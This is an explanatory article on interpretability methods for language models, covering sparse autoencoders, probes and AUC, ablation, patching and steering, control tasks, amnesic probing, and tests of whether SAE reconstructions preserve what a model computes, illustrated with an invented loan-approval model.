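# Faithful use of latent features in language models, and tests for spurious activations

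## Activations, sparse autoencoders and the basic interventions

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and computes which piece of text is likely to come next. Along the way it produces a very large number of intermediate values, called activations. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside such networks, have found many units that become active when a text has a recognisable property, such as being in French or describing information that a competitor could reverse-engineer. A unit can do this even if the model's output does not depend on the property. The unit may respond to a word that usually accompanies the property, or it may track the property well while the output depends on something else. Faithful use means that the output does depend on the property, by a rule that someone can state and check.

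### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, has 36 layers and a vector of 4,096 numbers per token. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each token's vector separately. Each part computes a change and adds it to the vector, and the running sum is called the residual stream.

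Earlier layers can influence later ones only through the residual stream. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) uses this to explain why small errors in the stream do more damage than large errors in the output of a single layer. For the same reason, the stream is a natural place to read or change a model's state.

### Features as directions, and superposition

Most of the tools assume that a property of the text corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write the assumption as a sum:

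x ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Here x is the activation vector, each w is the direction of one feature, and each f is the strength of that feature on the given text.

A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another. If a model represents more features than that, some of their directions have to overlap, which is called superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues studied it in small networks with artificial data, such as five features in two dimensions. The networks stored more features than they had dimensions when the features were sparse, meaning each was rarely active.

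An example with three features in a plane shows why sparsity matters. Suppose the features' directions have length 1 and are 120 degrees apart, and only the first feature is active, with strength 2. Projecting the activation onto the three directions gives 2, −1 and −1. If strengths cannot be negative, setting the negative values to zero recovers all three strengths exactly. But if all three features are active with equal strength, their contributions cancel and the activation is zero, so no method of reading the activation can distinguish this case from one in which no feature is active.

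Superposition is also one reason a single neuron (one unit of an MLP) can respond to unrelated things. If two neurons represent three features, at least one neuron must take part in more than one feature. Shi and colleagues point out that this can also happen without superposition. If two features are at right angles to each other and rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features, even though the features don't overlap and no information is lost.

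Researchers disagree about how badly neurons mix meanings in practice. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that the field misread its early evidence and that most neurons are understandable as they stand. Earlier work had looked at what makes neurons fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked instead at what they contribute, and found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the learned units described next. On the other side, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models and found that the number of neurons a model needs per token grows with its size. The largest Gemma 3 model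 needs about twenty times as many as the smallest.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to undo the packing. It takes an activation x from one place in the model and computes two things:

Encoder: z = σ(Ex + b)

Decoder: x̂ = Dz + c

The vector z has one entry per latent, and there are many more latents than dimensions. For Qwen3-8B, the Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-Scope*, used about 65,000 latents for vectors of 4,096 numbers. The function σ sets most entries of z to zero. Column i of the matrix D, written dᵢ, is the decoder direction of latent i, and x̂ is the activation rebuilt from the few latents that remain. The vectors b and c are fixed offsets. Training adjusts all of these to make the following loss small:

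L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. S(z) measures how active the latents are, and λ sets how strongly the loss penalizes that activity.

Lieberum and colleagues call the learned units "latents" and keep "feature" for whatever the model itself represents. The distinction is worth keeping because a low loss does not guarantee that latents match features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that SAEs with partly random components score almost as well as fully trained ones on standard tests.

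As a worked example, let the three directions in the plane be the decoder directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). Let the encoder read along the same directions, with all offsets set to zero. For the activation x = (2, 0.3), the readings are 2, −0.74 and −1.26. Only the first is positive, so z = (2, 0, 0) and the reconstruction is 2d₁ = (2, 0). The remainder is (0, 0.3), and its squared length is 0.09, about 2% of the squared length of x.

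Two latents could have rebuilt x exactly, with strengths of about 2.17 and 0.35, but the penalty discourages this. The penalty is λS(z), where S(z) is the sum of the strengths and λ = 0.4. The single latent gives a loss of 0.09 + 0.8 = 0.89, while the exact solution gives 1.01. A flaw in the penalty is that lowering the active latent's strength from 2 to 1.8 reduces the loss further, to 0.85, although the reconstruction gets worse. This is known as shrinkage, and later designs try to avoid it.

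The main versions differ in σ and in S(z):

- ReLU sets negative readings to zero and leaves the positive ones alone. Further sparsity has to come from a penalty on the sum of the strengths, which is where the shrinkage arises.
- TopK keeps the K largest readings and sets the others to zero. The number of active latents becomes a setting that the researcher picks in advance, and the loss needs no sparsity penalty.
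- JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold. A reading above the threshold passes unchanged and a reading below it becomes zero. The usual penalty counts the active latents, regardless of their strength. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, instead penalise the squared distance from a target count.

Suppose three latents have values of 1, 0.54 and −1.54 before the activation function is applied. ReLU keeps the first two. TopK with K = 1 keeps only the first, as does JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.6. The difference matters when interpreting an inactive latent, since under TopK it can be inactive merely because others were stronger on that token. He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, trained TopK SAEs and then converted them to JumpReLU, partly for this reason.

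### How a latent gets its label

Training produces numbered latents without names. The usual way to name one is to run a large collection of texts through the model, find the passages where the latent is most active, and look for what they share. A person can do this for a few latents, but for thousands, researchers give the passages to a stronger language model and ask for a short description. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a refinement that removes words from each passage as long as at least half of the activation remains, which strips away context unrelated to the latent.

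The decoder direction is a second source of evidence about what a latent represents. We can compare it with the model's vectors for output words to list the words that the latent makes more likely. In one example from Shu and colleagues, a latent activates on a passage about starch and cooking, and the words it promotes include "food", "Foods" and "products". The two methods agree here, but they may disagree for other latents.

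Researchers can also start with a property and look for latents that track it. They collect texts with and without the property, then rank the latents by the difference in average activation between the two sets. With either method, the label is based on the texts that someone examined, so it is best treated as a hypothesis about how the latent behaves on other texts.

### Probes and AUC

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations. The usual kind is linear: it computes a weighted sum of the numbers in x and adds a constant. In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, for example, Zhang and Ashley (2026) tested whether activations carry the information that a trade secret could be reverse-engineered. They kept the language model fixed, averaged the residual-stream vectors over the tokens of short labelled passages, fitted the probe's weights on one set of passages,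 and scored it on another. They also fitted readouts to the activations of one or five selected latents instead of the full vector.

They report the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen passage with the property than to a randomly chosen passage without it. Suppose three positive passages score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two negative ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The probe ranks five of the six possible positive-negative pairs correctly, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The AUC does not depend on the threshold for calling a passage positive or on the ratio of positives to negatives, which is convenient when a property is rare.

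A property is decodable if a probe can predict it. Information can be present even when a linear probe scores poorly. In an example from Shi and colleagues, two independent yes-or-no features share a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. A linear probe can account for at most half of the variance of either feature. If each feature is active 1% of the time, a probe that treats positive and negative values of h separately accounts for about 99% of the variance, and it fails only when both features are active at once. A high score is also limited evidence, because even networks with random, untrained weights make many properties of their input linearly decodable.

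### Ablation, patching and steering

Neither a label nor a probe shows that the output depends on the property. To test this, researchers change an activation midway through a run, compute the remaining layers, and compare the output with the original. Three kinds of edit are common.

**Ablation** takes away a latent's contribution:

x′ = x − (zᵢ − m)dᵢ

With m = 0, this sets the latent to zero, which is called zero ablation. Mean ablation sets m to the latent's average over many texts, which tends to keep the activation closer to what later layers normally receive. In the worked example, zero ablation of the first latent turns (2, 0.3) into (0, 0.3). The leftover error remains because the formula edits the original activation instead of replacing it with the reconstruction. Running the encoder again on (0, 0.3) raises the second latent from zero to 0.26. Because the directions overlap, editing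 one latent can change the measured value of another.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, ablated latents along their decoder directions at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They measured the entropy of the next-token prediction, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. Ablating some latents shifted this entropy much more than ablating latents from a comparison group of 50 chosen at random. Without such a comparison, it is hard to know whether an effect comes from the particular latent or from disturbing the network at all.

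**Patching** copies an activation from another run. If run A processes one text and run B a second text, the edit at a chosen layer and token is:

xᴬ ← xᴮ

Run A then continues with the copied vector. The two texts typically differ in one respect, such as whether a buyer can take the product apart. To patch a single latent, one uses the ablation formula with m set to the latent's strength in run B. Patching also works for features that need more than one direction. Shi and colleagues recount experiments by Engels and colleagues on models that represent the days of the week and the months as circles, each in a plane. Patching those planes changed the models' answers on two tasks.

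**Steering** adds a latent's decoder direction, whether or not the latent was active:

x′ = x + αdᵢ

A positive α strengthens the latent and a negative one suppresses it. The Qwen Team give an example of each. When a Qwen3 model mixed Chinese into its answer to an English prompt, suppressing a latent for Chinese text removed the mixing. Adding a latent for classical Chinese gave a modern story a classical style. These are single examples without a success rate. Steering can also use an α larger than any value that ordinary text produces, so the result may show what a direction can do to the output without showing much about what it does in a normal run.

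### Public collections

Training SAEs for a whole model takes a lot of computing power. Lieberum and colleagues used more than 20% of the computing power it took to train GPT-3. Most studies therefore rely on a few public collections of SAEs.

| Collection | Models and sizes | Places in the model | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma 2: 2B and 9B at all layers, 27B at three layers | Residual stream at all three sizes; attention and MLP outputs at 2B and 9B | JumpReLU |
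| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | Gemma 3: 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | Residual stream, attention output, MLP output | JumpReLU |
| Qwen-Scope (2026) | Qwen3: 1.7B, 8B, 30B-A3B; Qwen3.5: 2B, 9B, 27B, 35B-A3B | Residual stream | TopK, with K = 50 or 100 |
| Llama Scope (2024) | Llama 3.1: 8B | Residual stream, attention output, MLP output | TopK, converted to JumpReLU |

In model names, M and B stand for millions and billions of parameters. "A3B" marks a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion of its parameters on each token. Each SAE is specific to one place in one model, so a latent's number has no meaning outside that SAE. Latent 790 at layer 9 of Qwen3-8B is unrelated to latent 790 at layer 18.

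The collections also cover different kinds of model. Llama Scope and most of Gemma Scope and Qwen-Scope were fitted to base models, which are trained only to continue text. People mostly use instruction-tuned versions, which are trained further to answer requests. Gemma Scope 2 supplies SAEs for both versions of every model it covers, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds a set for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models.

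## What it means for a model to use a feature faithfully

When researchers report that a model "uses" a feature, they may mean any of several things, and evidence for one may not support another. Four claims about a latent and a property need to be distinguished. They are listed roughly from weakest to strongest, but each can hold when the next fails, and a latent can meet a later one without meeting every earlier one.

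1. Decodable: a probe can predict the property from the activations.
2. Tracks the criterion: the latent is active when the input meets the stated definition of the property and inactive when it does not, including in unusual cases.
3. Causally used: the output changes in the expected way when someone changes the latent and holds the rest fixed.
4. Faithfully used: the output follows a stated rule about the property in every case to which the rule applies.

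### An invented loan model

Suppose a bank has a language model that reads loan applications and answers "approve" or "refuse". The property is that the applicant is a minor, and the criterion is an age under 18 on the day of the application. The bank's rule is to refuse every application from a minor.

A researcher finds a latent that predicts which of a bank's applicants are minors with an AUC of 0.95. In the bank's files, most minors mention school and few adults do, so the latent may respond only to the word "school". When she tests it, the latent is active on a 40-year-old schoolteacher and inactive on a 17-year-old with a full-time job, so it does not track whether an applicant is a minor, even though that property can be decoded from it in the bank's files.

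A latent can track the criterion in both of these cases, and in many others like them, and still have no effect on the model's answer. The model may instead refuse everyone without a credit history, which minors rarely have. If so, the answer stays "refuse" when the researcher sets the latent to zero on a minor's application, and stays "approve" when she switches it on in an adult's application.

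In another version of the model, switching the latent on does turn an adult's approval into a refusal, so the model uses the latent causally. But the researcher has only tested applicants with ordinary incomes. The model approves loans for applicants with incomes above 100,000 even with the latent on, and it approves real minors with such incomes too. The bank's rule has no exception for income, so the use is not faithful. Faithful use would require a refusal at every income, loan size and wording of the application. Nobody can test all of these, so a finding of faithful use always depends on how well the tests cover the cases the rule applies to.

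A model's output can also depend causally on a latent that doesn't track what its label says. Suppose a latent labeled "minor" actually detects mentions of school, and the model uses it to refuse everyone whose application mentions school. Changing the latent changes the answer, so an experimenter who trusts the label will conclude that the model applies the age rule. The intervention shows that the output depends on the latent, but finding out what the latent detects requires a separate test.

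### Spurious activation and spurious use

The latent that is active for the schoolteacher shows spurious activation because it responds to something that merely accompanies the criterion. In spurious use, by contrast, the model detects a property correctly but relies on it where it should have no bearing. Suppose the bank also has the model check whether forms are complete, which depends only on whether every field has an entry. If the model marks complete forms from minors as incomplete because of the applicants' ages, it has detected those ages correctly but should not use them for this check.

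Spurious activation and spurious use require different tests. The token-injection tests described in a later section look for spurious activation by using texts that contain the typical words without meeting the criterion, or meet the criterion without those words. Finding spurious use requires both an intervention on the output and a rule about what the decision may rest on. The remedies also differ. A more accurate detector of minors would fix spurious activation but make the faulty form check worse, because the model would single out minors more reliably.

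### Other meanings of "faithful"

Interpretability researchers use the word "faithful" in at least four ways.

| What is faithful | The standard | An example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| An explanation | How the model reached its answer | The loan model's explanation cites income, but the answer depended on age |
| A reconstruction | The model's own predictions | Replacing an activation with the SAE's version of it changes the answer |
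| A circuit, meaning a subset of the model's parts | The behaviour of the whole model | The subset on its own approves loans that the whole model refuses |
| A model's use of a quantity | A stated rule | The model approves minors with high incomes |

Explanations, reconstructions and circuits are judged by how well they match the model, so they can be perfectly faithful to a model that does the wrong thing. An accurate account of the loan model would include its lending to rich minors, and would be faithful even though the model's use of age is not. Only the last row requires the model to match something outside itself. The LAWFUL framework, which a later section covers, uses this last meaning and takes its rule from physics.

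### Harding's three criteria for representation

Philosophers of cognitive science have long asked when an internal state represents something, as opposed to merely correlating with it. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) turned three widely accepted conditions for representation into tests for language models. Harding splits the model at one layer, so that the earlier layers turn an input into an activation vector and the later layers turn that vector into an output. A task consists of a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. The activations represent a property, relative to that task, if they meet the criteria of information, use and misrepresentation.

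Information means that the activations carry information about the property, since a state that is independent of a property cannot stand in for it. The test is a probe with a low average loss on inputs it has not seen. The loss puts a lower limit on the amount of information:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h) ≥ H(Z) − loss

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property Z before we look at the activations h, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The difference, I(Z; h), is called mutual information. If half of all loan applicants are minors, H(Z) is 1 bit. If a probe then predicts whether an applicant is a minor with an average loss of 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about that property.

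The use criterion requires the model to use this information to perform the task. A representation is supposed to help explain why a system succeeds, and it can't do that if no later layer uses the information. The test is to edit the activations so that the information is weaker, then see whether the output gets worse. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers read the information, so Harding asks that the edit make every plausible probe for the property less certain. The edit must also leave the results of probes for other properties roughly unchanged, since otherwise the worse output may have another cause.

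The output must also get worse "in an expected way". For example, a model continuing "the man with the children" might give "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If an edit that removes the subject's grammatical number brings both to 50%, this is evidence that the model was using number. If the edit instead produces 99% "was" and 1% "were", the output may be worse, but the model still treats the subject as singular.

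The misrepresentation criterion requires that the activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for some input, because representations should help explain a model's failures as well as its successes. Suppose that BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, the researcher would edit the activation until probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, while leaving other properties unchanged. If the suspicion is right, BERT should then assign a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical.

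These criteria are an ideal that no experiment can fully meet, because none can check every plausible probe or every other property. Researchers instead train several probes and control for a limited list of properties. Harding accepts this and treats the strength of the evidence as a matter of degree. The criteria are also meant as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a strict definition.

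Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes a similar account with four conditions: the state carries information about a feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Behaviour is robust if small changes in circumstances do not disrupt it. The account covers objects and concepts as well as properties. Unlike Harding's, it does not tie representation to a task or require misrepresentation, and Yetman uses the example of a map of Toronto to argue for both choices.

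One objection to tying representation to a task is that it leaves out part of what a representation explains. A map of Toronto explains how someone who has it can get from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, and also how they can get between any other two points in the city. If we say only that the map represents the streets for the purpose of one trip, we lose that wider explanation. Yetman grants that this is no serious fault in a method for practical tests. Harding fixes the task on purpose, to avoid having to settle whether a model's internal states refer to the world at all. The wider view is more useful for faithful use, because a rule covers a range of cases, while a result from one set of loan applications is evidence about that set.

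The other objection concerns misrepresentation, which Yetman concludes need not be on the list of criteria, because success and failure depend on how a system uses a representation as well as on its accuracy. A driver who holds an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost, while one who keeps to the highways will do well with a map that has only the highways right. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which sets out conditions for beliefs in language models, also finds the criterion redundant for its purposes.

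The examples are weaker objections than they seem, because Harding already says that misrepresentation usually, though not always, makes performance worse. The highway map misrepresents the side streets, and it shows that a false representation can be harmless on some trips. That is compatible with requiring that representations be capable of error. The study of latents needs some form of this requirement, because calling a latent's response to the schoolteacher spurious makes sense only if there is a standard by which the latent can be wrong.

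Harding's information criterion corresponds to decodability, and the use criterion corresponds to causal use. None of Harding's three criteria requires the output to follow a particular rule in all cases, so a loan model could represent an applicant's age by Harding's standard and still approve loans to rich minors.

### Why readability is necessary but not sufficient

If the activations at some point in a model carry no information about a property, nothing computed from those activations alone can depend on it, because further processing cannot restore lost information (the data-processing inequality). In this sense, a property must be readable before a model can use it. A failed probe is weaker evidence that the model cannot use the property, because the information may be at another token or in a form the probe cannot read.

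The same inequality shows why being able to read a feature from a model's activations proves so little. Activations are computed from the text, and if they preserve enough to identify it, anything that can be worked out from the text can also be worked out from them. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) showed that, under a mild assumption, a model's context-dependent word vectors contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence. The loan model's activations would carry the applicant's age even if the model had never learned anything about age, because the application includes the date of birth.

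Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, use Othello-GPT, a model trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, to show why accurate probes don't prove that a model uses a feature. Probes predicted from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. But the probes might have extracted the list of moves from the activations and been trained to apply the rules of Othello, in which case the probes, not the model, computed the state of the board. To rule this out, researchers have to edit the activations and check whether the model's moves change to fit the altered board.

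### Control tasks

From about 2019, researchers who studied language models began to ask how much of a probe's score came from the probe itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, worked with ELMo, a language model from 2018, and probes for parts of speech such as noun and verb. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45, and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. The tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can only predict them by memorizing which word has which tag. They then defined:

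selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the random tags, for a selectivity of 4.5. Its high score on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo, because it did almost as well on a task with no structure to find. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered real accuracy by 0.1 points.

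Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but probes on the second layer were more selective (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer may have been able to identify each word more easily.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* disputed this method, arguing that a probe that reads a property does not differ in principle from one that learns the task, so researchers should use the best probe they can find. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a different kind of probe, which scored 74.5% on a control task, about 20 points below its score on real parts of speech. It was the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper also questioned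 the assumption that a random task measures only the probe. A model's activations contain the identity of each word, which a probe needs to look up the random tags.

Researchers still use control tasks, designed to rule out specific shortcuts. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well using position alone. One of the controls therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main results beat this control, by an average AUC of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, treats high selectivity as evidence that the activations genuinely encode the property. That interpretation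 is reasonable, but high selectivity supports only the claim that the property is decodable.

### Properties a model has no reason to use

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether a model would encode a property that could not help with its task. Their models read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first. In one experiment, they kept only training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the decision. They trained other models on an equally large sample of the unfiltered data, then probed both sets of models for tense on new sentences.

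The scores were almost identical. In one type of model, the probe identified the tense 82.8% of the time after training on past-tense pairs and 82.9% after ordinary training. Guessing would give 50%. The results for the number of the subject and the object were similar. The scores were high partly because the models started with word vectors that already contained information about tense. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, the scores fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above chance and nearly equal.

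A further experiment used artificial strings of the letters a, b and c. The task was to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, and the experimenters inserted a "c" at random into half of the strings. The inserted letter was unrelated to the right answer, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Smaller models encoded it less, which suggests that models with spare capacity keep information the task does not require.

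### Amnesic probing

These experiments compare models for which a property is useful with models for which it is not, so they cannot show whether a particular trained model uses what it encodes. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) addressed this question by removing a property from BERT's activations and measuring how much worse the model predicted words. They trained a linear probe on the final activations, projected out the directions it had found, and trained a new probe on what remained. They repeated this until no probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label, then had BERT predict words from the altered activations.

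The method has two controls. The first deleted the same number of directions at random, to check that the damage was not simply the result of deleting directions. The second supplied the correct labels again and retrained the output layer to see whether accuracy recovered, which would indicate that the lost information was the property itself. BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly before any removal.

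| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
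| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could accurately detect where phrases start and end, but removing that information did no harm. Removing part-of-speech information did far more damage than random deletion. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with the damage from removal.

The result for grammatical relations is weaker than it looks, because deleting 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional vectors leaves very little, and deleting random directions lowered accuracy almost as much. When Elazar and colleagues supplied the labels, accuracy also recovered only to 73.8%, compared with over 92% for the other properties. For phrases, the table covers only the case in which BERT can see the word it is predicting. When the word was hidden, as it mostly is in BERT's training, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy from 57.7%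 to 56.9% for starts and 56.2% for ends. Both drops are slightly larger than those from random deletion, so BERT seems to use phrase boundaries very little at this layer, rather than not at all.

The repetition is essential because deleting only the one direction that a probe has found, as many studies do, does not remove the property (Jiang, 2026, *Refit the Probe*). Suppose the activations store a yes-or-no property y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first number. Deleting that number gives (0, y). The old probe now fails, but a new one can read y from the second number without loss. If the later layers also read the first number, the model's performance collapses even though the information is still there. If they read the second, performance doesn't change and the property looks unused, so neither outcome shows whether the model needs the property.

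Jiang found this pattern in small models trained on tasks such as tracking whether a string contains an odd number of ones. A probe refitted after the deletion recovered its original accuracy in every case he checked. In one pretrained model, deleting the single direction lowered accuracy by 0.02%, while repeated removal of the kind Elazar and colleagues used eliminated nearly all of it. The same problem applies to SAEs, since ablating one latent also deletes a single direction. If the ablation has no effect, the model may still be using the property through other latents. Repeated removal is also limited, because it only removes what linear probes can find.

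### Grammatical number in BERT

Predicting words in general is a loose test of use, because many words can be predicted without any given property. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, chose a task that a model cannot solve without the property in question. In "The boy that holds the keys [hidden verb] to the movies", BERT has to prefer "goes" to "go", so it needs to know that "boy" is singular. They distinguish a functional encoding, on which the model relies, from a spurious encoding, which a probe can read and the model does not use. (This is not the same as spurious activation, where a unit responds to the wrong thing.)

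They used amnesic probing to erase grammatical number at either the subject noun or the hidden verb, one layer at a time. The table shows the drop in task accuracy, in percentage points, for some of BERT's layers.

| Where they erased number | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 9 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject noun | 32 | 28 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden verb | 1 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 33 |

Deleting the same number of random directions at these layers lowered performance by at most 1 point. BERT depends on the grammatical number stored at the noun's position in the early layers and at the verb's position in the late layers, so this information must move from the noun to the verb in between. It mostly moves indirectly, through other tokens. Stopping the verb's position from attending to the noun lowered performance by about 10 points, while stopping all tokens from attending to the noun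 lowered it by up to about 40.

The noun's grammatical number in the late layers is a clear example of a property that is readable but unused. Probes could read it almost perfectly at every layer, but erasing it at layer 9 or later made no difference to the task. A few layers earlier, the same information in the same word was necessary. A claim that a model uses a feature therefore has to include the layer and the token.

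Lasri and colleagues also found that BERT encodes number along different directions in nouns and verbs. Erasing number at the noun using directions learned from verbs did not reduce BERT's accuracy, nor did erasing it at the verb using directions learned from nouns. A single probe trained on both could read number from either without revealing this difference.

The study establishes causal use, but not that BERT follows the rule of agreement throughout. For that, one would also want to show that changing the subject from singular to plural changes the verb to match, whatever other nouns stand between them. Erasing information cannot show this, but interchange interventions, which a later section explains, can because they replace one value with another.

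### Predicting activations from properties

Ordinary probes also do not show how much a property contributes to the activations. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from wav2vec2, a speech model. A probe could identify the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. The two tasks have different labels and levels of difficulty, so these accuracies do not show that the speaker contributes more to the activations.

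Their encoding probe reverses the direction, using linear regression to predict the activations from a list of known properties. One then leaves out a group of properties, refits the regression, and measures how much more of the variation in the activations is unexplained. Because the other properties stay in, the increase measures what the missing group adds beyond them. If we left "minor" out of such a regression for the loan model but kept "mentions school", an increase would suggest that the activations carry information about age beyond what the mention of school provides.

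In wav2vec2, sounds and acoustic properties contributed more than the speaker's identity, although the speaker was easier to decode. The speaker's identity contributed more in the top layers of a version that Shen and colleagues had trained further to identify speakers. A probe could still decode speech sounds from those layers, but leaving the sounds out of the regression made almost no difference. In BERT, word identity contributed more than syntax. Leaving out syntax still increased the unexplained variation, so syntactic probes on BERT do not succeed only because the model encodes word identity.

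The method helps show that the activations track a property, not just that the property can be decoded from them, as long as the likely correlates are on the list. An omitted correlate can still account for the result, and the size of a property's contribution depends partly on how richly the researchers describe each property. Shen and colleagues also point out that the method only observes the activations, without intervening on them. The size of a contribution doesn't show how much the model uses the property. The applicant's age could account for a tiny share of the variation in the loan model's activations and still determine every answer.

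## Whether a sparse autoencoder preserves what the model computes

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns to rebuild as much of the variation in a model's activations as it can from a few latents, whether or not the model uses that variation. If the loan model relies on something the SAE fails to rebuild, studying the latents won't reveal how the model decides. Researchers compare the rebuilt activations with the originals and check whether the model still works when it runs on the rebuilt ones.

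### Explained variance and the replacement test

The usual measure of how close the two sets of activations are is explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

Here x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of the activation x, x̄ is the average activation, and E is an average over many tokens. A score of 1 means the reconstruction is perfect, and a score of 0 means it is no better than using the average activation for every token.

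An SAE can have a high explained variance and still lose information the model needs. Suppose the loan model's activations vary along two directions at right angles, with a variance of 9 for income and 1 for age. An SAE that reconstructs income perfectly and always fills in the average age has an explained variance of 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. If the model's answer depends on age, this SAE has lost the information the model needs to compute it.

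The replacement test can detect this. Researchers substitute x̂ for x at one layer, run the remaining layers, and compare the predictions with the original ones. Three measures are common. The rise in loss measures how much less probability the model gives to the actual next token. KL divergence measures how much the next-token probabilities differ between the two runs. Top-1 agreement is the share of cases in which both runs rank the same token first. All three are averages over the test texts, so the SAE that drops age could pass on ordinary web text and fail on loan applications from minors.

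Some papers report the "loss recovered" instead, which compares the reconstruction with setting the whole activation to zero. If the original loss is 2.0, the loss with zeros is 10 and the loss with the reconstruction is 2.4, the SAE has recovered 95% of the loss. The percentage looks high because zeroing the activation raises the loss so much. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, proposed converting the rise in loss into an equivalent reduction in training compute. He estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time usually made a model perform like one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, replied that it's hard to find the right scaling curve for a given model, which makes the conversion difficult.

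Ablation experiments can still be valid when an SAE gets a poor result, because ablating a latent leaves in place whatever the SAE failed to rebuild. But if the ablation changes nothing, the model may still use the property that the latent represents, through the part that the SAE missed.

### A certificate for new text

A replacement test covers only the texts in the sample. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, derived a bound that also covers new text from the same source. They first run the SAE on a set of calibration texts and collect every latent that is ever among the k strongest. They call this collection the feature pool. The model then runs on reconstructions that use only latents from the pool, which makes it a proxy for the original model. The bound is:

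R(M) ≤ R(proxy) + ε + Δη

- R(M) is the risk of the original model, meaning its expected loss on new text.
- R(proxy) is the proxy risk, the expected loss of the model running on the restricted reconstructions.
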